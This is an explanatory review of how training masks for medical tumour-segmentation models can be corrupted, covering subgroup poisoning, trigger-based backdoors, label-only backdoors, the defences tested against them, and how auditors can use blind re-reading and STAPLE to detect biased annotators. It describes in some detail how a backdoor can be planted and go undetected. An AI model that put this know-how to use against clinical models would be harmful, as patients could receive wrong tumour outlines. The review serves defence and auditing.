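Masks attached to the wrong scans were especially harmful. Vorontsov and Kadoury shuffled the masks among a share of their cases once, before training, and found that this lowered the Dice score far more than discarding the same share of cases. A mismatched mask is worse than no mask because it labels healthy tissue as tumour and often labels the real tumour as background. Anyone who opens the scan with its mask will usually see the mismatch.

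### When only some of the masks are wrong

Most of these experiments altered all or nearly all of the training masks. An attacker may be able to alter only some, so studies that vary the share of poisoned masks are closer to a real attack.

Strijbis, Gurney-Champion and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of annotation imperfections and auto-curation*, tested altered masks of the parotid glands, the salivary glands in front of the ears. They trained 3D U-Nets on 100 glands and raised the share of altered masks from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. They tested a consistent error, which extended the gland 1 cm towards the side of the head, and a scattered error, which extended or shrank it in a random direction.

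When fewer than 50% of the masks were altered, scattered errors did more damage than consistent ones. Above 50%, consistent errors did more damage, and the models reproduced them closely. This fits the prediction that a consistent error becomes dominant once it affects most of the masks. The researchers estimate that altering even 15% of the masks lowered the Dice score by about 0.018, and altering 30% lowered it by about 0.025. The training set had only 100 glands, so a minority of false masks left noticeably fewer correct ones to learn from.

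Strijbis and colleagues also found that errors in the test masks could hide the damage done by altered training masks. Removing the altered masks from training clearly improved the score on clean test masks, but much of this improvement disappeared when the test masks contained similar errors.

*Few-shot annotation correction for lightweight retinal vessel image segmentation* reports a clearer change when about half the training masks were altered. The researchers displaced the vessel masks in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training images. U-Net's scores changed little up to 50%, then sharply. The experiment tested only these five proportions, so it cannot show exactly where the change begins.

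Real mistakes seem to do less damage than the large simulated ones. In *MPVT+*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected CT scans of 739 patients with liver tumours and identified those with visibly poor masks, which were misaligned with the tumour, spread into neighbouring tissue or were incomplete. A U-Net scored 0.751 when none of its training masks were poor, 0.732 when half were and 0.706 when all were. The drop to 0.732 was small enough to be due to chance.

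Cheng and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on honest errors in tumour masks, because the errors they studied were real rather than simulated. Their evidence is less useful for understanding an attack, because the poor masks were wrong in many different ways and much of the error could cancel out. An attacker who wanted tumours to look smaller would shrink all the outlines.

Shared training can also dilute one contributor's errors. In *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025), researchers manipulated the labels of one participant in a federated system that outlines teeth on X-rays. Excluding that participant improved the shared model only slightly, which suggests that the manipulated labels had done limited damage to the average score. An average would not show whether a particular group of patients was affected more.

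### Pre-training on poor masks

Developers often pre-train a model on a large collection whose masks may be poor, then fine-tune it on a smaller set closer to the intended use. Jaus and colleagues tested how much mask quality matters at each stage.

In one study, researchers took four collections of abdominal CT scans, with between 100 and 5,200 cases each, and replaced the original organ masks with the output of seven existing models. These substitutes varied widely in quality, with average Dice scores against the originals ranging from 0.39 to 0.91 in the largest collection. The researchers then trained the same type of U-Net on each version.

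For models used directly after this training, better masks generally led to better outlines. The gains shrank as the masks approached the quality of the originals, especially in the largest collection, where the number of scans seemed to make up for some of the errors. The blood vessel results suggest a limit to the benefit of extra scans, which did not help when they all had the same boundary error.

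The results were very different when Jaus and colleagues fine-tuned the models on one of two separate datasets with good masks. Most pre-trained models did better than models trained on the good masks alone, and the quality of the pre-training masks made almost no difference. Even pre-training on the worst masks helped. Training for twice as long on the good masks alone brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the extra scans. The researchers think pre-training teaches a model the general structure of the body, and fine-tuning teaches it the details.

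If this also holds for tumours, an attacker who shifted the outlines in a public pre-training dataset might achieve little if the developer later fine-tuned on trustworthy masks. The smaller fine-tuning set would then need the most protection. But the study covered only organs, whose shape and position are much more predictable than a tumour's, and its fine-tuning stage was as long as its pre-training stage. A developer who fine-tuned briefly, or on masks from the same compromised source, might not get the same result.

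### Are segmentation networks robust to bad labels?

Several papers report that segmentation models are robust to errors in their training masks, at least to some extent. Vorontsov and Kadoury called their models surprisingly robust to random warping, and *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) describes a plain U-Net for heart ultrasound in almost the same words. The results for randomly switched voxels and real liver tumour masks also suggest this.

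Most of this evidence concerns scattered errors, or errors in a minority of masks. It is compatible with the large losses from shifted and shrunken masks, because those errors were consistent and affected most or all of the training set. These networks therefore generally tolerate errors that leave the typical mask close to correct. The jagged liver masks were an exception, since they lowered U-Net's score although they were centred on the true edge.

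Another argument for robustness is that serious errors are too rare to matter. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports that an organiser of a brain tumour competition looked through the masks of 1,201 test cases from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). If errors were equally common in a training set, they would affect far fewer than half of the masks.

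However, some of those errors followed a pattern. In 43 cases, annotators had labelled blood as actively enhancing tumour, probably because both look bright on the same type of MRI image. These were only 3.6% of all cases but could have been a much larger share of the patients with bleeding, and that share determines what a model learns about blood. A quick visual check would also miss the small boundary shifts that did damage in other experiments. The 10.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how common consistent errors of a millimetre or two are.

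Simulated errors are artificial, since no real annotator moves every outline by the same number of pixels, but Wang and colleagues found that models can also pick up ordinary differences in how people draw. They used lung nodule scans that each had four masks by different radiologists, and trained a separate U-Net on each of the four sets. Every model scored slightly higher against its own set, at 0.88 to 0.89, than against the other three, at 0.85 to 0.87.

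None of these experiments included an attacker, and they could make a real attack look either more or less dangerous than it is. Altering every mask exaggerates what one annotator could do in a large project. Many of the errors were so large that a reviewer should have caught them, such as masks that left out more than half of a breast tumour. But the researchers spread the errors over all patients, while an attacker could choose which patients to affect. They also kept correct masks for testing, which a developer under attack might not have.

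## Poisoning aimed at chosen patients or set off by a hidden signal

An attacker can confine the damage to certain patients in two ways. In subgroup poisoning, the attacker alters masks only for cases that share a recognisable feature, such as scanner, hospital or tumour type. The trained model then draws wrong outlines for new patients with that feature. In a backdoor attack, the attacker pairs false masks with training scans that carry a hidden signal, called a trigger, and the trained model works normally except on scans with the same trigger. Either attack can leave the average test score almost unchanged.

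### Why the share within the group matters

Suppose a training set has 1,000 cases, including 60 from one scanner, and an attacker draws the tumour edge 2 mm inside its true position in 40 of those 60. The false masks make up 4% of the dataset but two thirds of that scanner's cases. A model's outline roughly follows the majority of masks among cases it cannot tell apart, so the attack's effect depends on whether the model can tell that scanner's images apart from the others.

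If the model can tell this scanner's images from the others, the scanner's 60 cases act almost like a separate training set in which 40 of the masks are false. When honest outlines scatter by 2 mm, the outline that minimises cross-entropy for that scanner's patients moves inward by about 1.4 mm. If the scanner's images look like all the others, the 40 false masks are mixed with 960 correct ones and the outline moves by only about 0.07 mm.

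Scanners often differ in noise, sharpness and contrast, so a network could plausibly learn to segment images from one scanner differently. A group defined only by hospital records, such as patients with a particular insurer, would be much harder to target because the scan does not show who belongs to it. Many groups fall in between. For example, two tumour types may look different in most patients but alike in some, so false masks for one type would partly affect the other.

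### Research on subgroup poisoning

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced the attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) for models that assign one label to a whole example. They defined a subgroup as a set of examples that lie close together under some distance measure. They found subgroups either from recorded characteristics or by clustering a neural network's internal representations of the data.

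The attacker adds mislabelled examples to the training set without knowing exactly what else is in it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 126 poisoned examples produced a 74% error rate in one subgroup, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. On a collection of face photographs, 29 examples increased the error in one group by 50%. The attacker did not have to change any images once the model was in use.

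An annotator who can change existing masks has an advantage over this attacker. Adding 40 false cases to the 60 from the scanner would make 40% of the resulting 100 cases false. Altering 40 of the original 60 would make 67% false, because it also removes 40 correct masks.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, models that base predictions on similar training examples cannot avoid this weakness. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the most common label among the training cases most like it, so an attacker who controls most of those labels can determine the prediction. Deep networks are more complicated, but several existing defences had clear limitations against the attack in their experiments.

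Some groups may be easier to attack than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that this depends partly on how well the data separate into classes. Where the classes overlapped, nearly all subgroups were vulnerable to a similar degree. Tumour edges may resemble this case, since voxels on either side can look alike, but the study did not use medical segmentation masks.

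*Fragile Giants* (2024) places subgroup poisoning between attacks on overall accuracy and attacks on a few known cases. Subgroup poisoning is worrying for hospitals because an attacker could harm future patients without knowing who they will be.

All this research concerns classification, and there appears to be no published test of subgroup poisoning on tumour outlines. In the closest segmentation experiment, Parikh and colleagues shrank the masks of women's faces, and the model then drew smaller outlines of them. They were studying fairness, but an attacker would alter the masks in the same way. Together with the scanner arithmetic, their result makes subgroup poisoning of tumour masks plausible, but it does not show how many false masks an attacker would need in a real hospital dataset.

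### How a backdoor works

A backdoor uses the same majority effect on a group that the attacker creates by adding a trigger to scans. If every training scan with the trigger has a false mask, 100% of the triggered scans are poisoned, even if they make up only a tenth of the dataset. The attack still depends on the network learning to detect the trigger.

In segmentation, the attack success rate is the share of the targeted object's pixels to which the model assigns the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is present. A second test checks whether the model still works normally on images without the trigger.

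Segmentation is harder to backdoor than classification, and *ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons. The attack has to change the labels of many pixels instead of one label per image. Segmentation networks combine information at several scales, which makes them less sensitive to a small local signal. They also learn which things normally appear together, and a false label may not fit its surroundings.

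### Results on kidney tumours and the spleen

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, tested backdoors on CT scans of 210 patients with kidney tumours. They poisoned 30% of the training data by adding a faint signal to the images and relabelling the tumour as healthy kidney. They measured overlap by IoU, given here as a percentage:

| Model and test scans | Tumour IoU | Kidney IoU |
|---|---|---|
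| Unpoisoned model, clean scans | 56.2 | 93.8 |
| Poisoned model, clean scans | 54.5 | 93.4 |
| Poisoned model, triggered scans | 21.0 | 92.7 |

On clean scans, the poisoned model's tumour score was 1.7 points below the unpoisoned model's, no more than the variation between test rounds. On triggered scans, the score fell from 54.5 to 21.0, equivalent to a drop in Dice score from about 0.71 to 0.35. The model labelled 71% of tumour pixels as kidney. The kidney score hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the organ outline would have missed the attack even on triggered scans.

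In the same study, segmentation was harder to attack than classification. Feng and colleagues compared four kinds of trigger, and each succeeded more than 99% of the time in a model that classified photographs of skin lesions. In a model that segmented kidney tumours, success rates ranged from 22% to 71%, even though the researchers had poisoned three times as large a share of the data.

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack on 3D Grey Image Segmentation*, attacked a model that outlines the spleen on CT. They had 41 scans for training and 20 for testing. In one version of the attack, the attacker controlled the whole training process and poisoned a fifth of the data. In the other, the attacker retrained someone else's model on a small set of poisoned scans.

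| Model | Dice score on clean scans | Dice score on triggered scans |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 0.958 | Not applicable |
| Attacker controlled all training | 0.950 | 0.517 |
| Attacker retrained an existing model | 0.947 | 0.653 |

The false masks were the correct ones rotated by 180 degrees. A reviewer who viewed one over its scan would probably see that it was wrong, so this method would work best where nobody reviews the masks. The lower Dice scores show only that the outlines became worse, not whether the model moved the spleen to where the attacker wanted it.

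These two studies are good evidence that a medical segmentation model can contain a backdoor and still do well on ordinary test scans. They are weaker evidence about what an annotator could do, because the researchers altered images as well as masks and controlled training. Neither tested moving a tumour's edge by a few millimetres, which would be harder for a clinician to notice than a missing tumour.

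There is little other medical evidence. *StealthMark* (2026) describes backdoors in medical segmentation as "rarely explored" and proposes a harmless use for them as hidden ownership marks. A developer could plant one and later use it to prove that someone had copied the model, so finding a backdoor does not always mean the model was attacked.

Most medical backdoor research still concerns classification. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied general-purpose models adapted to classify chest X-rays and tissue slides. It found that a backdoor planted through one model could also work in another, although how well this worked varied greatly between models and datasets.

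### BadSeg and the Segment Anything Model

The broadest tests of segmentation backdoors, reported in *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), mainly used street scenes for self-driving cars. The paper's set of attacks, called BadSeg, made a model miss a car, label it as a person, mark a car on an empty road or label a pavement as road. With three widely used networks, 91% to 98% of the targeted pixels received the false label, and accuracy on clean images stayed close to normal.

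Some of the attacks were more selective. When a single object carried a trigger, the model gave about 90% of that object's pixels the false label but still labelled similar objects correctly. Another version worked only on red cars that carried the trigger. If such attacks worked on medical scans, an attacker might erase one of several tumours from the model's output, or affect only triggered scans from one hospital.

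A trigger can affect an object without touching it. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) made cars disappear from a model's output by placing a small picture elsewhere in the scene. This works because the network uses a pixel's surroundings to label it, though the effect was weaker when the trigger was further away. A clinician who looked closely at a tumour might therefore miss the trigger that had changed its outline.

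Rare objects were harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues could make a model label 94% of car pixels as road but only 1% of train pixels, which they attribute to the small number of trains in the training data. A small patient group may therefore be easier to target, because an attacker needs fewer false masks to outnumber the correct ones, but harder to attack with a hidden trigger, because the network may have too few examples to learn it.

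The study also covered the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model that outlines whatever object the user points to. SAM does not name the objects it outlines, so the researchers attacked the shape of the mask instead. Attempts to distort or erase the mask succeeded 91% of the time, and attempts to add a false one succeeded 92% of the time. Developers have adapted SAM for medical scans, and of these results, the distorted masks are the most similar to a misdrawn tumour. But the test used photographs of chemistry experiments, and the success rate does not show how far the boundaries moved.

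### Defences against segmentation backdoors

Zhang and colleagues tested six defences that other researchers had developed mainly for classification. The first three in the table are meant to remove the backdoor or stop the model from learning it, and the others are meant to detect triggered images.

| Defence | Method | Result against BadSeg |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Retrain the model on clean data | Success fell from 91–98% to 49–58% at best |
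| Pruning | Remove parts of the network that respond little to clean images | Success stayed at 89–98% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Use training losses to find suspicious examples and reduce their influence | Success stayed at 78–91%, and clean accuracy fell |
| STRIP | Flag images whose predictions stay unusually stable when mixed with other images | Found at most 11% of triggered images |
| TeCo | Flag images whose outlines change unusually when the image is degraded | Found 12–38% at its most sensitive setting |
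| Beatrix | Flag unusual patterns in the network's internal values | Found at most 12%, except for 55% in one attack |

The detection methods did little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a segmentation attack changes labels in only part of an image, which leaves a weaker overall trace than relabelling the whole image. Fine-tuning helped most, but the model still gave about half of the targeted pixels the false label.

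*RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026), a newer defence, did much better. It builds on the observation that a backdoor can change a network's final answer more than its internal representation of the image. For example, the last layer may label a car as road while earlier layers still contain evidence of a car. RePAIR looks for such contradictions and corrects the affected pixels, without retraining the model or needing any correct masks.

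The researchers tested RePAIR on eight attacks, including four from BadSeg. With one network, the attacks originally succeeded on 61% to 97% of targeted pixels, and RePAIR cut this to between 0.5% and 8%. With a second network, it cut success to about 0.5% or less, though accuracy on clean images fell by 3.5 percentage points. The defence was less effective on everyday photographs, where 5% to 20% of targeted pixels still received the false label.

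RePAIR shows that a defence against segmentation backdoors can work, although the six earlier ones failed. Its value for tumour outlines is still unknown. Brosch and Maag tested attacks that swapped one class of object for another, and a network's internal layers may hold much less evidence about whether a tumour ends 2 mm further out.

Brosch and Maag also found that a defence's effect could vary widely between attacks. In one network, fine-tuning cut the success rate of BadSeg's car-erasing attack to 13% but left that of the pavement attack at 98%. Fine-tuning also roughly halved the network's average accuracy on clean images. A hospital therefore could not assume that a defence that stopped one backdoor would stop another.

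### Backdoors planted by changing only labels

Standard backdoors require access to the training images, but Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels. They changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 without altering any photographs. The trained model then classified 99.4% of trucks as deer when their images carried the trigger, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points.

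A model can learn to respond to a trigger it never saw in training because labels affect how its weights change at each training step. The researchers chose false labels that changed the weights in much the same way as training on triggered images would have. Simpler methods of choosing the false labels needed roughly ten times as many.

The attack has limits. With one type of trigger, 1,000 false labels gave a success rate of only 21%. The attack also worked less well when the attacker knew only some of the training images. It succeeded about 40% of the time when Jha and colleagues took 1,500 labels designed for a small network and used them to adapt a large pre-trained one. In every case, someone still had to add the trigger to an image when the model was in use.

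A check for false labels can fail if it relies on a model trained on them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, checked whether each image's label agreed with the labels of similar images. They scored the check by the chance that it would rank a false label as more suspicious than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one test, the check scored 0.546 when it used the poisoned model to measure similarity and 0.967 when it used a separate model that was not trained on the labels.

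Better detection did not always stop the attack. A related check that also used the separate model removed the backdoor for one pair of classes, but about a quarter of the attack's success remained for three other pairs. An attacker who knew how this check worked could choose false labels that were more likely to pass it.

No published study seems to have tried this kind of label-only attack on segmentation masks. It could work, because segmentation networks also learn by adjusting their weights to fit labels, and a mask contains millions of labels that an attacker could change separately. In a related experiment, Jha and colleagues found that the attack became stronger when the attacker could give each image a mixture of classes instead of a single class.

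Other evidence suggests that a label-only backdoor would be difficult to plant in a tumour segmentation model. In the kidney study, segmentation was much harder to backdoor even though the researchers could change the images. Medical datasets are also smaller. Changing 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 affects 1,000 images, but 2% of a 200-case tumour dataset is only four scans. An annotator may not see most of the other cases, and the false areas needed to plant the backdoor might be obvious to a reviewer. It is therefore an open question whether label-only backdoors carry over to tumour masks.

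A simpler version for street scenes uses a trigger that naturally appears in some images. Abbasi and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used buildings as the trigger, changed only the masks and succeeded on 73.7% of the targeted pixels. A medical equivalent might use a metal implant visible on some scans. This would amount to subgroup poisoning aimed at patients with implants, and nobody would have to alter a scan at any stage.

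### What access each attack requires

Every attack here involves false masks, but only some can be carried out by an annotator alone.

| Attack | Change training scans? | Change the patient's scan at use? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup poisoning | No | No | Classification; a similar test on face masks |
| Backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger | No | No, if the feature is already there | Street scenes |
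| Label-only backdoor with an added trigger | No | Yes | Classification |
| Standard backdoor | Yes | Yes | Kidney tumours, spleen, street scenes |

An annotator who can save masks but not scans would need help to plant a standard backdoor. Lan and colleagues assume the attacker is an outside company that supplies both images and labels. In medicine, Feng and colleagues suggest that an attack could occur when hospitals send patient data to another company for training, or in federated learning.

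To use the backdoor, someone would have to get the hidden signal into the chosen patient's scan before the model receives it. They could do this by interfering with the scanner, the image archive or the connection between them, or by placing an object where it would show up on the scan. This person might not be the one who altered the training data, and the attack could come months or years later.

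Anyone with that much access could often harm the patient more simply, for example by altering the scan to hide the tumour or changing the finished outline. With a backdoor, though, an attacker could use the same small signal on many patients instead of making a new change for each tumour. A standard backdoor still requires access at two separate times, which makes it a less likely threat from an annotator than subgroup poisoning, although researchers have tested backdoors more thoroughly on medical scans.

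## Telling altered outlines from ordinary disagreement between experts

Honest experts rarely draw the same outline, so a mask that differs from a second expert's is not evidence of tampering. An auditor has to check whether an annotator's masks consistently differ from other experts' in the same direction, and whether the pattern could have an innocent explanation.

### Why experts disagree

*Tumor delineation* lists three main causes of disagreement between experts: how clearly the target shows on the scan, how far they think it extends, and drawing rules that are missing or interpreted differently.

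The visibility of a tumour can greatly affect how closely experts' outlines match the reference. *Radiotherapy quality assurance program of ongoing clinical trial* describes a test in which several hospitals outlined tumours in the same patients with recurrent ovarian cancer. The average Dice scores against the reference outline were 0.46 and 0.52 for two patients with clearly visible tumours, but 0.20 and 0.005 for two whose cancer had seeded around the liver or across the abdomen.

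Experts can also see the same things on a scan and disagree about which belong in the tumour outline. In *Considerable interobserver variation in delineation of pancreatic cancer on 3DCT and 4DCT*, some observers included a bile duct stent and others left it out. In one patient, five observers included a suspicious lymph node and the rest did not. A written rule might settle both questions, but more careful drawing would not. *A GORTEC survey on low-risk CTV-P2 delineation in head and neck cancers* cites a study in which shared guidelines raised the median Dice score between centres from 0.73 to 0.83 for areas of suspected spread.

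Specialists also use outlines for different purposes. *Feasibility of deep learning-based tumor segmentation for target delineation and response assessment* had an oncologist and a neuroradiologist outline the same gliomas independently, to represent the doctors who plan radiotherapy and those who report whether a tumour is responding. A planner may prefer to include a doubtful edge, while someone measuring growth mainly needs to draw it the same way each time.

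### How much they disagree

For the *LiMT* liver dataset, Liu and colleagues measured agreement between five radiologists who corrected the masks. The Dice score was 88.46% for tumours and other lesions, compared with 96.15% for the liver itself. After a majority vote and a joint review of doubtful areas, the lesion score rose to 94.78%. The earlier lesion score is the better guide to ordinary disagreement, because the joint review was meant to produce agreement.

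Four other sources give comparable figures. In *Multicenter Validation of Foundation Model Adaptation for Automated Pancreatic Tumor Delineation*, Aktas, Sen Tasci and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists independently outline 30 pancreatic tumours, and one radiologist outline 30 tumours again after three weeks. In *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two physicians' outlines of tumours that had spread to the brain. *ReMIND*, a brain surgery dataset, compared two neurosurgical fellows' outlines of ten tumours. *Overview of the Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation* compared annotators' outlines both before and during radiotherapy.

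| Tumour | Who drew the outlines | Dice score | Distance between outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver lesions | Five radiologists | 0.88 | Not reported |
| Pancreas | Two radiologists | 0.74 | 5.3 mm (HD95) |
| Pancreas | One radiologist, twice | 0.84 | 4.5 mm (HD95) |
| Brain metastases | Two physicians | 0.80 | 2.5 mm (HD95) |
| Brain, bright edge on MRI | Two neurosurgical fellows | 0.92 | 0.7 mm (average) |
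| Brain, no bright edge | Two neurosurgical fellows | 0.86 | 1.2 mm (average) |
| Head and neck, before treatment | Several annotators | 0.75 | – |
| Head and neck, during treatment | Several annotators | 0.56 | – |

The *ReMIND* scores come from only five tumours of each kind and may be unusually good. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reports that scores between experts typically range from 0.74 to 0.85 for whole brain tumours, and that one expert's repeated outlines vary by about 20%.

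A Dice score against a second reader's outline is therefore a poor test for tampering. The pancreatic tumours averaged about 5 to 6 cm across. Shrinking a sphere of that size by 2 mm on every side gives a Dice score of 0.87 to 0.90 against the original, which is higher than the score between the two honest radiologists.

Honest differences between experts can also run consistently in one direction. *GLOW-FDG* (Fritsak, Rokuss and colleagues, 2026) compared two radiation oncologists' outlines of melanoma that had spread through the body. One oncologist's total tumour volume was typically 24% smaller than the other's, and it was at least 20% smaller in about three quarters of patients. This was partly because they did not always mark the same tumours, but their volumes for individual tumours also differed by a median of 23%. For a spherical tumour 30 mm across, that difference moves the edge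 by 1.3 mm, as much as in some of the altered masks in the training experiments.

### How a human audit works

In a blind second reading, another expert outlines a sample of finished cases under the same protocol, without seeing the existing masks or knowing who drew them. The masks have to stay hidden because an auditor who corrected a false one might end up confirming it. In the bladder study described earlier, physicians who corrected a wrong outline left 70% of the error in place.

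Software then calculates the average signed surface distance for each case. A negative value means that the annotator's edge lies inside the second reader's. The table shows invented results for two annotators, in millimetres:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator P | −2.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
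| Annotator Q | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.3 |

Both annotators' outlines differ from the second reader's by an average of 1.2 mm, ignoring the sign of each difference. A trained model is more likely to copy Q's errors because they are consistent, while P's are scattered.

An average over the whole surface can hide a large local error, so the auditor should also look at where the outlines differ. In one case in *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer*, most annotators were within 3 mm of each other over most of the tumour, but their outlines were spread over 18 mm at its lower end.

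An auditor can measure how consistent an annotator is by putting some scans back in the annotator's queue after a few weeks and comparing the two outlines. *Determination of institute-specific CTV-to-PTV prostate margins* used this design for a healthy organ, with two oncologists outlining ten prostates twice, several weeks apart, without seeing their earlier work. Repeats measure only random variation, because an annotator who always draws the outline 2 mm too far in will probably do so both times.

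The second reader also has outlining habits. If an annotator had drawn the smaller of the two melanoma outlines and an auditor the larger, the comparison alone could not have shown who was departing from the protocol. Using several second readers from different hospitals makes it less likely that one person's habits will decide the result.

Comparing groups of cases removes much of this problem. In the earlier example, the attacker moves the edge 2 mm inward in 40 of the 60 cases from one scanner. Suppose the attacker drew 200 masks in all. The average shift is only 0.4 mm over all 200 masks but 1.3 mm for that scanner. If the second reader always draws 0.5 mm further out than the protocol requires, the attacker's outlines will appear 0.5 mm too far in on the other scanners and 1.8 mm on this one, but the difference is still 1.3 mm.

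The auditor can make the same comparison by hospital and tumour type. A difference may still have an innocent cause, such as a scanner that blurs tumour edges. If other annotators' masks show the same shift on that scanner, the cause is more likely to be the images or the protocol than one person's conduct.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Checking 20 annotators on each of three scanners takes 60 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level about three would look suspicious by chance. A sensible next step is to re-read a fresh sample from any group that stands out.

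### How many cases to re-read

The number of cases depends on the size of the shift, how much honest readings vary, and how sure the auditor wants to be. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real shift (90% power) at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × variance / (average shift)²

Suppose the signed differences between readings have a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, so their variance is 2.25. If the annotator has moved every edge by 1 mm, then n = 10.5 × 2.25 / 1², or about 24 cases. (A more exact calculation for such a small sample adds about two.)

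If the annotator has moved only a tenth of the edges, the average shift is 0.1 mm. The variance rises slightly, to 2.34, because only some cases are shifted. The audit then needs 10.5 × 2.34 / 0.1², or about 2,460 cases.

| Share of cases shifted by 1 mm | Average shift | Cases to re-read |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 mm | 24 |
| 50% | 0.50 mm | 106 |
| 25% | 0.25 mm | 410 |
| 10% | 0.10 mm | 2,460 |

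The 1.5 mm figure is an assumption. Studies of expert variation usually report other quantities, such as Dice scores or unsigned distances. *Decreased 3D observer variation with matched CT-MRI, for target delineation* gives a standard deviation of 4.4 mm for cancers behind the nose, but that describes the spread at individual points on the surface. Much of that spread would cancel out in an average over the whole tumour.

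In the melanoma data, one oncologist's volumes ranged from 37% smaller to 3% larger than the other's for the middle half of tumours. On a 30 mm sphere, this corresponds to moving the outline between 2.1 mm inward and 0.2 mm outward. If the differences follow a bell curve, this gives a rough estimate of 1.7 mm for their standard deviation. Using 1.7 mm instead of 1.5 mm raises the two main results to 31 and about 3,130 cases.

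Re-reading more cases is more efficient than having more people read each one. If the annotator and the second reader contribute equally to the 1.5 mm, averaging four second readers would cut the sample from 24 cases to 15 but raise the number of readings from 24 to 60.

Choosing the right group to sample matters even more. In the scanner example, 40 false masks in a dataset of 1,000 give an average shift of 0.08 mm. By the formula, detecting that shift would take nearly 4,000 re-read cases, four times as many as the dataset contains. Within that scanner's 60 cases, the average shift is 1.3 mm, and about 19 re-read cases would be enough. A random sample of the whole dataset is therefore a weak check for subgroup poisoning, and an auditor with limited time would do better to sample each scanner, hospital and tumour type separately.

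### How STAPLE combines several masks

Some projects have several annotators outline every case. They can then combine the masks by majority vote or with STAPLE, an algorithm introduced in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004). STAPLE estimates a consensus mask and each annotator's reliability at the same time. The head and neck competition in the first table merged its annotators' masks with STAPLE.

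STAPLE describes each annotator with two numbers. Sensitivity is another name for recall, here measured against the true mask, and specificity is the share of background voxels that the annotator leaves unmarked. Nobody knows the true mask, so the algorithm starts with a guess about reliability and alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current reliability figures to calculate the probability that each voxel is tumour.
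2. Use those probabilities to recalculate each annotator's reliability.

Suppose three annotators outline a tumour in a row of ten voxels. A marks voxels 3 to 6, B marks 3 to 7 and C marks only 5 and 6. Of their 30 labels, 11 are tumour, so STAPLE starts with a tumour probability of 11/30, or 0.37, for every voxel. Suppose each annotator's sensitivity and specificity both start at 0.9.

A and B marked voxel 3 but C did not. If the voxel is tumour, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If it is background, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The probability that it is tumour is therefore:

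(0.37 × 0.081) / (0.37 × 0.081 + 0.63 × 0.009) = 0.84

The same calculation gives the other voxels:

| Voxels | 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by | Nobody | A and B | All three | B only |
| Tumour probability, round 1 | <0.01 | 0.84 | >0.99 | 0.06 |
| Tumour probability, round 2 | <0.01 | 0.96 | >0.99 | 0.02 |

In the second step, STAPLE adds up the tumour probabilities across the row, which gives an estimated tumour size of 3.74 voxels. C marked 2.00 of these, so C's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.53. B's specificity falls to 0.80 because B marked voxel 7, which is probably background. In round 2, C's failure to mark voxels 3 and 4 counts for less, so the tumour probability of those voxels rises to 0.96.

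After more rounds, the consensus settles on voxels 3 to 6. A has perfect scores, B has a specificity of 0.83 and C has a sensitivity of 0.50. An auditor would learn that C tends to draw tumours too small and B slightly too large.

### When most annotators share an error

The result changes if two of the three annotators make the same mistake. Suppose the tumour actually fills voxels 3 to 6 and A marks it correctly, but B and C both mark only 4 and 5. B and C might be colluding, or might have had the same training or accepted the same false pre-annotation.

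STAPLE gives voxels 3 and 6 a tumour probability of 0.04 in the first round and 0.002 in the second. The final consensus is voxels 4 and 5, with perfect scores for B and C. Annotator A, the only one who was right, gets a specificity of 0.75 and appears to draw tumours too large. A majority vote would produce the same false mask, but would not score anyone's reliability.

This happens because STAPLE assumes that annotators make their errors independently. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) notes that people trained at the same institution may share consistent errors, which makes STAPLE overconfident. STAPLE also needs at least three annotators unless there is other information about them, because two masks alone cannot show which annotator is wrong.

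Han and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they used STAPLE to combine three real physicians' outlines for 20 patients. Two physicians' outlines scored 0.95 and 0.97 against the consensus, while the third's scored 0.79. Han and colleagues explain that two physicians who agree closely pull the consensus towards their own way of drawing.

Experts did not always prefer the outlines that scored higher against the consensus. Physicians chose between two outlines without knowing who or what had drawn them, and nobody judged their own. In 87% of comparisons, they preferred the outlines of a model that had scored 0.84 to those of the physician who had scored 0.95. After adjustment for differences between raters and patients, the estimated chance of preferring the model fell to 56%, which still does not match the ranking by consensus score.

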